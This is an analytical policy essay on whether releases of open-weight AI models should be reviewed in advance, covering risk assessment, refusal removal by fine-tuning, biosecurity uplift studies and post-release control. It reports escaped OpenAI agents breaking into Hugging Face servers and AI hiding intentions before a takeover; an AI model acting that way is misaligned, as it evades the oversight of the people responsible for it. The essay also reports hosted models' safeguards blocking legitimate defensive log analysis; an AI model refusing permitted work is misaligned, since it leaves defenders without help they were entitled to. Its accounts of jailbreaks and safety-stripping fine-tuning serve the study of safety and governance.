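The company behind Tern, the invented gene-therapy model, could face a 90-day review under one scheme and identity checks on its users under another. Opponents of prior approval would let it publish the weights on its own judgement and leave the police to deal with anyone who misused them. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* calls this regulating "conduct, not code". It compares proposals to ban Chinese open models with the campaigns against strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, when officials saw some misuse and treated the technology as the threat. The essay is about bans, but the same principle would also rule out requiring a licence to publish.

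Much of the dispute is over whether a developer must show that a model is safe enough to release or the government must show that releasing it is dangerous. Prior approval puts the burden on the developer, and safety is hard to show for a model with thousands of uses.

### What people gain from the weights

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe the benefits of open models and acknowledge the limits of those benefits in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Some of the 25 authors work for organizations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

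The benefit of open weights is clearest in research. Companies regularly retire hosted models, so other scientists cannot repeat experiments that used them, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. Scientists who study how a model works internally need its weights. Others need a model without safety filters, as one team did to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic speech. But tracing a bias to its source requires the training data as well as the weights.

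Outsiders can also examine open weights without asking the developer, which matters most when the developer does not want them examined. Members of marginalized groups have often found harms in digital products that the makers had missed. Publication makes this scrutiny possible but does not guarantee that anyone will carry it out.

The commercial benefits are easier to see. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. A start-up can avoid that cost by building on the published weights. In a letter of 22 July 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other signatories cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's own network. Nearly half of those who responded used open-weight models in their products, though the figure may not hold for other firms. Any company with servers can sell access to an open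 model, and this competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. But it does little to change the market for AI chips, which a few suppliers dominate.

Users who hold a model's weights can also change the developer's rules about what it will discuss, for good or ill. With a hosted model, the developer alone sets those rules for everyone. An agency with the power to refuse publication would add another gatekeeper, and people who distrust concentrated power dislike that even when they trust the current officials.

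### When hosted models refused to help

The best evidence for the defensive value of open weights comes from a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents got into the company's servers and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, as saying the safeguards couldn't distinguish whether his team was defending or attacking.

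Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days, and none of the attack data or the credentials in the log left the company's systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it.

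The intruders were unreleased OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test, for which the company had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that such incidents call for better containment by the companies that control closed models, not for federal review of every downloadable model, which would make Washington "the national software-release office".

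The break-in is good evidence that a defender may need a capable model on its own premises, but it is a weaker argument against review. Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A hosting company could approve security teams in advance and relax its filters for them, though the teams would still have to send their logs to an outsider. Reviewers might also have cleared GLM-5.2 for publication. The incident does count against any review so slow or strict that defenders have nothing suitable to download when an attack begins.

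### Working out what a release adds

Opponents of prior approval often say that attackers can learn little from a model that they could not find elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues propose checking such claims by estimating a release's marginal risk in six steps, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies, on subjects from scams to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. The analyses often lacked a comparison with existing tools. A model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, for example, but so may a web search. In a summary for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the researchers called an MIT study a cautionary tale about leaving that comparison out. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it cannot show by itself that open weights add to it.

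The table follows one of their two worked examples, the automated search for security flaws in software.

| Step | Question | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would look for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw to get in |
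| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Defenders use similar tools, protect systems in layers and pay outsiders to report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What evidence is there that open models make it worse? | No known case of an attacker succeeding this way; even the host of a closed model would struggle to tell hostile searches from legitimate ones |
| 5. New defences | How easily could defenders respond? | Fairly easily, since they can use AI too and have better access to their own systems |
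| 6. Assumptions | What could make this analysis wrong? | Defenders might lose their lead in tools or fail to invest, or better models might favour attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk here. They reached the opposite conclusion about their other example, fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these images much easier to produce, victims had already been harmed, and good defences seemed hard to find. The risk of open weights therefore needs to be assessed separately for each kind of misuse.

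The verdict on software flaws is also more than two years old. Hugging Face later ran into the difficulty noted at step 4. But its attackers also carried out an entire intrusion without a person directing each move, which casts doubt on the assumptions at step 6. The attackers were closed models, so the incident does not prove that open weights add risk. Still, Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models only four to seven months behind closed ones on such skills. Anyone applying the 2024 answer to a 2026 model needs to go through the steps again.

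Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not compare benefits with risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also leaves open what to do when the evidence for step 4 is missing, as it was for most kinds of misuse in 2024.

### NTIA's advice to monitor

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to let developers keep publishing weights while it watched for signs of danger and prepared to act.

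Monitoring in this sense meant that the government would support research, encourage standards and, where appropriate, compel audits and disclosures, including from the makers of closed models. It would develop warning indicators and thresholds, track how quickly open models caught up with closed ones, and keep enough experts on staff to interpret the results. If heightened risks emerged, it could restrict access to models or take other measures.

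NTIA's chapter on policy options, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, listed the drawbacks of restricting weights too early. Restrictions could slow safety research and drive investment and talent abroad, and the risk would remain if other countries kept publishing. Badly drawn rules could also fail to cover harmful models. For example, people make abusive sexual images with models far smaller than the 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights) at which the report's definition of a dual-use model began. Some commenters added that free-speech law protects the publication of weights. The agency also criticized a hands-off policy, which it said would leave the government less able to understand the risks or prepare for them.

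NTIA acknowledged that, under the plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. If that model's weights were already public, the government could use the evidence only to restrict later models.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's answer

In 2026, the immediate threat to open weights was a possible ban on Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese labs over alleged theft by distillation.

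On 24 July a group of companies replied with a letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories in *Fortune* that day. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported 77 three days later, and Microsoft reported more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories compared open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. They argued that closed models can also be broken into, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They admitted that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. In response, they proposed giving defenders comparable models, funding more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and avoiding "premature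 restrictions".

They also asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A supporter of review could agree if "demonstrated" includes harm shown in a controlled test. But if someone must get hurt first, the protection would come too late for weights already in circulation. The letter endorses rigorous evaluation but leaves open whether a company could publish a model that did badly in one.

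Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered on 27 July that his company had never called for a ban. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good", and said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. He wanted mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable ones entirely. He wrote that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

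Amodei agreed with the signatories on access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily favours defenders. Biology worried him most, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population against it would take years even if all went well.

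The Hugging Face case supports the signatories' argument about computer security, where a defender can use the same kind of model within hours. It is much weaker evidence about biology, because a vaccine developer with an excellent model would still need trials and factories. Amodei wanted tests before release to settle such questions, but that would be difficult. Testers can measure how much a model helps a simulated attacker, but they would find it much harder to measure what thousands of unknown defenders, researchers and small firms might do with it. A decision based on tests alone could therefore leave out most of the benefits while including the harms.

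Critics also doubted Amodei's motives. Masnick (2026) charged in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company would ban everything that makes open-weight models good, and noted that it had never released one. The commentary *Cui Bono* pointed out that Amodei's proposals suited Anthropic's business, but it also found commercial motives on the other side, where Palantir signed the letter while working with Nvidia to sell custom open-weight models to the US government. Since both sides have money at stake, their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

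### Open releases in exchange for antitrust protection

Some supporters of open weights accept testing as part of a bargain. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed one between Congress and the leading AI companies. The companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, any company that used the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

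The scholars worry most about dependence on China. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. In a US government test in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Open models need not have weak safeguards, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted attempts to hijack it at least as well as every DeepSeek model did.

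They accept evaluations because a useful release must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and of little use to rivals who want to copy the company's best work. The Manhattan Institute thinks such models exist but only in a narrow range, so somebody has to check that a model falls inside it. Unlike a licence, which permits a company to publish, passing this evaluation would require it to. Developers who did not want the exemption would take on no new duty, so a university or start-up could still publish without asking for permission.

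The bargain might not work if companies wanted their models to fail evaluation. Leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, and a lab that kept the exemption while its models repeatedly failed would benefit without giving anything in return. The evaluators would therefore have to watch for companies that exaggerated a risk as well as those that hid one. The exemption may also be too much to concede. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and without the exemption Congress would have nothing to offer the companies.

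Hedlin instead wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. A developer that didn't meet the standards would not be paid but could still publish. Both plans reward developers for submitting to tests, but neither would stop a developer that didn't want the reward from releasing a dangerous model.

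### Who benefits and who bears the harm

The people who gain from a release are often not the people it endangers. A start-up chooses to use an open model to save money, while the victim of an attack may never have heard of the model. Fake sexual images are the clearest example so far, because the people pictured had no say in the release of the models and gained nothing from it. The harm may also be impossible to undo. Kapoor and colleagues judged that nobody could realistically stop those models from spreading, since many run on a phone or laptop. A rule that turns out to be too strict is easier to reverse, because a government can repeal it but cannot recall released files.

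Defenders of free publication reply that restrictions also hurt people who had no say, such as patients whose treatment comes too late. If an economy comes to depend on three or four AI companies, that dependence may also be hard to reverse. Defenders can add that prior approval might not have prevented even the harm from fake images. The models involved were small, and reviewers checking whether a model could help someone cause a pandemic or carry out a cyberattack would probably have approved them.

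*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, argues for acting in advance only when waiting for the first warning sign would be too late. This condition covers a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike, but it doesn't cover criminals who use open models for hacking.

This test works well for hacking, where small incidents usually come before large ones and defenders can learn from them, but badly for an engineered pandemic, where the first attack could be the catastrophe. If Amodei is right about how long defences take, a warning would not leave enough time. Someone who accepted the test could therefore oppose requiring approval for almost every model and still want a check on the few that might help start a pandemic, which is close to the narrow review Bloomfield and colleagues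 proposed. Testers would have to recognize those few before anyone downloaded them, and allow for how others might modify the weights afterwards.

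## Whether testing before release can show what altered weights will do

Reviewers test the weights that a developer plans to publish, but other people may later alter them so that the model stops refusing requests, or train it to be better at a dangerous task. A review before release is useful only if its tests can predict what these altered versions will do.

### What refusals reveal

Developers train most models to decline harmful requests, and testers can easily count how often the models do so. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI for biological risks, reports refusal rates for 52 models from ten developers. The rates ranged from fewer than 10 per cent of dangerous queries to almost all of them. These figures are useful for a hosted model, because customers get the version with the safeguards. For an open-weight model,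 they describe only the original file, not versions that users have altered.

Training a model to refuse changes its behaviour but removes little of what it has learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards for open-weight models, quotes Jain and colleagues, who compared the usual effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back. According to rough figures in a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, trained refusals fail after a few steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights, while a method designed to resist tampering lasts for hundreds.

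Safeguards on open weights still stop people who use the original file and don't look for another, but a reviewer worried about a determined attacker should discount them almost entirely. Cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos went slightly too far when he told CBS News that they are "effectively meaningless".

Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. If an open-weight model refused in the same way, the tester might record a low score and conclude that the model was weak. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a test of planning biological attacks because it refused to answer, but after OpenAI altered it, it beat the human experts.

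### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI deliberately produced that altered version before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this approach malicious fine-tuning. The developer acts as an attacker would, making the model as dangerous as it can, and tests that version instead of the one it plans to release.

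OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and more than $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It made one version that almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. It then trained the model further to improve its performance in biology and, separately, in hacking. It kept these versions private and published only a general account of how it made them.

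Four tests covered the main biological risks. They measured tacit laboratory knowledge and the ability to find mistakes in written procedures, work out why an experiment had failed, and plan an attack. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. OpenAI compared the altered model with two sets of other models and, where it had their scores, with human experts.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its closed model o3, in a version that did not refuse requests. The company had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was probably below that level too. OpenAI also compared it with three open-weight models that attackers could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

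| Compared with | How the altered gpt-oss did in biology |
|---|---|
| o3, on OpenAI's four tests | One point better on tacit knowledge, worse on the other three |
| Open-weight models, on the same tests | Best overall, but by a clear margin only on failed experiments |
| o3, on four tests from SecureBio | About the same on average |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser, on SecureBio's tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
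| Human experts | Better at planning attacks, much worse at finding mistakes in procedures |

The 1.2-point gap mentioned earlier may refer to a different version of gpt-oss or a different combination of tests.

OpenAI did not alter the rival open-weight models, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them, and the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add. OpenAI also used its best training methods, which few attackers could match. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model produced no further gain. These facts make the result more convincing, though an attacker who has the weights can keep trying for years.

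OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

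SecureBio, an outside group, worked with OpenAI on the additional tests. OpenAI also asked outside specialists to comment on its method and followed some of their advice. But OpenAI set the threshold and made the decision, so the process was closer to consultation than to review. Özcan and colleagues object that the process relied on the company's own framework and had no external oversight.

An outside reviewer would struggle to do the same work independently, because the people best able to alter a model are usually those who built it. Those developers may also want to release the model, and a half-hearted attempt to alter it would produce a reassuring score. A reviewer could ask for evidence of effort, such as a record of how the model's scores rose during the extra training, which Wallace and colleagues published for the attack-planning test. The reviewer could also hold back some test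 questions and hire a second team to try to do better. Each team would create a model more dangerous than the one under review and would need to guard it at least as carefully.

Such testing is expensive, and few developers seem to do it. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open weights and looked at 37 families of these models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

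### Newer models and the loss of a safe comparison

OpenAI could use o3 as a benchmark because it was a strong model that the company had judged to be below its danger level. That comparison became less useful within weeks of the gpt-oss release, when, according to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

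Open-weight models have since improved a great deal. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, which outscored human experts at disguising DNA fragments, also beat the median expert on the other two tasks that Liu and colleagues set. The Next Web reported that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and that the model refused none of the tasks it was given. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind.

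The developer of a model this capable would struggle to repeat OpenAI's argument, which requires a closed model that is at least as strong and that testers have confidently placed below the danger level. Such closed models are becoming scarce. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports. AISI's figures are about hacking, so they do not show that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 in biology. But if Anthropic could not rule out this risk for its own hosted model after extensive testing, comparing an open-weight model with Opus 4.6 would not rule it out either.

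When reviewers compare a model with other open-weight models, each strong release makes it easier for the next model to pass, even if the total risk keeps growing.

RAND also tested several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said in a 2026 interview that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, but she gave no scores, so her account does not show how close the models were on any particular task. She also said that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap, and that many capable actors could do it. This finding matters more for a reviewer, because it means that attackers would need far less than the budget OpenAI had assumed just to stop a model refusing.

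Guerra was more cautious about what this would let an attacker do. Getting information out of a model is a small step, she said, because an attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. The risk is hard to test across all these steps, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of the process. She thought the ideal safeguard would survive tampering but doubted anyone would ever build one.

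### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data is the most promising defence against tampering so far. *Deep Ignorance* trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. It then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the kind of material that had been removed, using up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

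Even against this much retraining, the filtered models had at least the tenfold advantage described earlier over defences added after training, and they did not do visibly worse on unrelated subjects.

The experiment also confirmed that filtered models can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with the question, for instance through a search tool. Filtering is therefore more useful against people who don't know what to look for than against an expert who already has the relevant papers. Someone who downloads open weights can connect the model to any search tool or private library without the developer knowing.

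The experiment's results also may not hold for larger models. The model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger one with more knowledge of ordinary biology might infer some of what the filter removed. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that the attack the researchers tested was cheap, and that studies have yet to establish how well the defence works as models grow. An attacker with the budget that OpenAI imagined could afford much more retraining.

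A weaker form of filtering made little difference to gpt-oss. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from the training data and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. To see what the reduction had achieved, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without it. Once OpenAI had stopped both models from refusing, they did about equally well in biology.

This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it. But it means a reviewer cannot accept a developer's statement that it filtered the data as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The reviewer needs to know how the model performs after an attempt to restore that knowledge. OpenAI's results may suggest, as Wallace and colleagues cautiously put it, that attackers would gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, but trying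 this would provide better evidence.

Filtering training data looks less reliable for models that learn from biological sequences. Fine-tuning can sometimes restore the excluded knowledge quickly, and the weights may already contain useful traces of it before fine-tuning.

### From test scores to laboratory work

Even a perfect measurement of how altered weights perform on a test would not show how much they would help an attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists several reasons scores can mislead. The training data may contain material resembling the test questions, which inflates the score. Developers may train for the test without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers have not generally established that success in written or computer-based tasks predicts success in a laboratory.

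Tests also go out of date as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method for estimating how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. A reviewer who looked only at an average across old and new questions could therefore miss the improvements that matter most.

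SecureBio, whose tests the leading AI companies use, wrote in its *2025 in Review* that it was still an open question how scores translate into real-world risk. Two studies published in 2026 tried to get closer to an answer by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform with a model's help.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding problems, usually one each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

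Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. That comparison somewhat favoured the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. Most participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so more practised users might have done better.

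The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), took place in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet, and the other had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. After four hours of training in using AI, all participants spent eight weeks working alone and without human guidance on five tasks that together stood in for reverse genetics, the process of making a virus or other organism from its genetic sequence.

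Very few people in either group completed the workflow, and AI made no significant difference to how many did. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured whether someone could produce a correct answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether someone could carry out the work. A novice with accurate instructions may still contaminate a sample, or may not notice that the cells look wrong and so never ask the model about them. The contrast suggests that computer-based tests, including those OpenAI used, can greatly overstate what a beginner would achieve in a laboratory.

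The trial does not show that models are harmless in practice. So few people finished the laboratory workflow that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its participants were novices using models from mid-2025. Neither study tested anyone like the radicalized microbiology researcher in the earlier example, who already knows how to handle samples and might lack only better planning and advice.

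Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, are more alarmed. They think current models can already guide motivated users through key parts of making a weapon, and they want tests that follow the structure of the whole task. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that models can do this for beginners, but it supports testing the whole task, because a test of only the written stages leaves out the stages where most participants failed.

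Automation might also reduce the need for practical skill. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble harmless DNA with a standard kit. A person gave the model the manufacturer's guide and photographs of the equipment, and passed on any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The model did better with the real robot than it had in simulation, perhaps because it did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulator. This was one routine step, far short of making a virus, but the computer-based test understated what the model could do in a laboratory.

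Reviewers could not run an eight-week trial for every model. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, the companies had already replaced the models tested. Such trials would be more useful for checking the quicker tests. If researchers found that people got practical help only from models above a certain score on those tests, reviewers could study any new model that scored above it more closely.

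### Better tools after release

Published weights stay the same, but people keep finding better ways to use them. An important example is the AI agent, in which a model uses software and other tools to carry out a task in many steps. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, warns that agents and biological tools may together have capabilities that testers don't see when they evaluate each alone.

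Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that the agents they tested could perform initial interactions with specialized biological tools, which might make those tools easier for non-experts to use. The study did not show that the agents could design anything dangerous, and the researchers called for tests of that question.

This particularly affects models such as Tern, the hypothetical tool for designing gene-therapy viruses. Reviewers might approve the release of its weights partly because only a few specialists could operate it, and they might be right at the time. If someone later released a free AI agent that could run Tern for a beginner, that reason would no longer hold, even though nobody had changed the weights.

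Coding agents may also make alteration easier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* suggests that they could help more people fine-tune a biological model on data its developers had deliberately left out, or build new models designed to have harmful abilities. Removing safeguards now requires a skilled engineer, but might then require only some money and patience. A test that counts how many steps of retraining a safeguard survives would give the same result, even though more attackers could carry out those steps.

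Reviewers can allow for some of this. OpenAI gave its altered model a web browser because its earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk. Reviewers could go further and connect the weights to the best agents available, including closed ones. If open-weight models remain a few months behind on such skills, these tests would give some idea of what people could soon do with freely available agents. Reviewers could also require a model to score well below the danger level, so that moderate improvements would not push it past that level. They would have to guess how large the margin should be, since nobody can test with tools that do not exist yet.

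### What a reviewer could certify

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Mila institute, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He did not expect more investment to solve this in the foreseeable future. A reviewer who certified a set of weights as safe would therefore be claiming more than the evidence could support.

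The reviewer could still make a narrower claim, specifying the attacker, the tests and the date. For gpt-oss, the reviewer might have written, "In August 2025, a skilled team with a large computing budget could not make this model better overall than o3 on eight biology tests." Other specialists could check that claim, and anyone who produced a better altered version could disprove it. The table does the same for other claims developers might want a reviewer to endorse.

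| Claim | What a reviewer could certify |
|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | How often the original file refuses, with no assurance about altered copies |
| The model lacks dangerous knowledge | How much retraining it withstood, and how it did when testers supplied the missing information |
| The model adds little to existing risk | How it compares with named public models on given tasks, after testers have altered all of them with equal effort |
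| A beginner could not use it to make a weapon | How beginners did in a trial with this model, or with one that scored at least as well |
| Nobody could use it to cause a pandemic | Nothing |

Such statements would be most useful for models with limited abilities. If an altered model still did badly on basic biology, even with a browser and a good agent, a reviewer could say with some confidence that it would give an attacker little help. Reviewers could probably clear most models this way, at moderate cost.

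A model is much harder to certify if, after alteration, it matches experts on the most difficult tests. The laboratory trial suggests that such a score may not mean the model can help a beginner in practice, but there is little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. A reviewer could honestly report only that the tests did not rule out serious harm. The final decision-maker would then have to decide whether that uncertainty was enough to keep the weights private, and more testing might not resolve it before the deadline.

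## What can still be controlled after weights are published

Officials deciding whether to allow the release of a model with uncertain risks would worry less if someone could correct a mistake later. The developer of a hosted model usually can. On 12 June 2026, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains, so it disabled both models for every customer.

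The order may have been a mistake. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that this did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, 2026). A company can withdraw a hosted model quickly and restore it if the withdrawal was a mistake.

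### The same order for a downloaded model

The day after the order, Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the timing as a deliberate response. Z.AI must have trained the model well before the order, but it advertised access without borders.

If a government had then given Z.AI the order that Anthropic received, the company could have deleted its own files and closed its online service, but a hospital or a hacker with a copy of GLM-5.2 could have kept using it as before. Z.AI would also have had little to investigate. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, but nobody keeps such records for a model that runs on a user's own computer.

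When people say that weights cannot be recalled, they mean that nobody can delete, repair or monitor the copies that others already hold. Governments and companies can still influence how many more people get a copy and how easily they can run it.

### Hosting sites and file sharing

Removing a model from a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub mainly hinders casual users, because it makes the model harder for new users to find. GitHub told NTIA that most material on the public internet is obscure by default, and that a model becomes widely available only when platforms help people discover it. Removal does not affect people who have already downloaded the model, and they can still share it with others.

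A developer can also bypass the hosting sites. Mistral AI did so in December 2023, when it released Mixtral 8x7B by posting a BitTorrent link. If Mistral had disconnected its own computers a day later, other people could have kept sharing the file. An official who wanted to stop them would have had to find each one, in whatever country they lived. People still need to find such a link, and social networks and search engines could remove it, but this did not stop LLaMA from spreading after it leaked.

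### Cloud companies and hardware

Anyone with the weights of a very large model still needs powerful chips to run it, and most people rent these from a cloud company. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, so legal measures such as takedown requests are more promising against these models than against small ones. A cloud company that sells ready-made access to a named model knows what it is running and could stop within a day. One that only rents out machines would have to inspect its customers' files to find the model, and customers with confidential data would object.

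Pressure on American cloud companies does not affect anyone who uses a foreign provider or owns suitable machines. Nor does it affect the use of small models, including image generators that run on a phone or laptop. People can also shrink large models, for example by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 500 at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. A model that needs a data centre when reviewers examine it may run on much less hardware a year later.

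Export controls on chips can make it more expensive for a country to train and run many models, but a small group needs relatively few chips to run one. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of these controls failed even at the national level, citing the narrowing gap between Chinese and American developers. Their evidence does not show how wide the gap would have been without the controls.

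### Licences and business users

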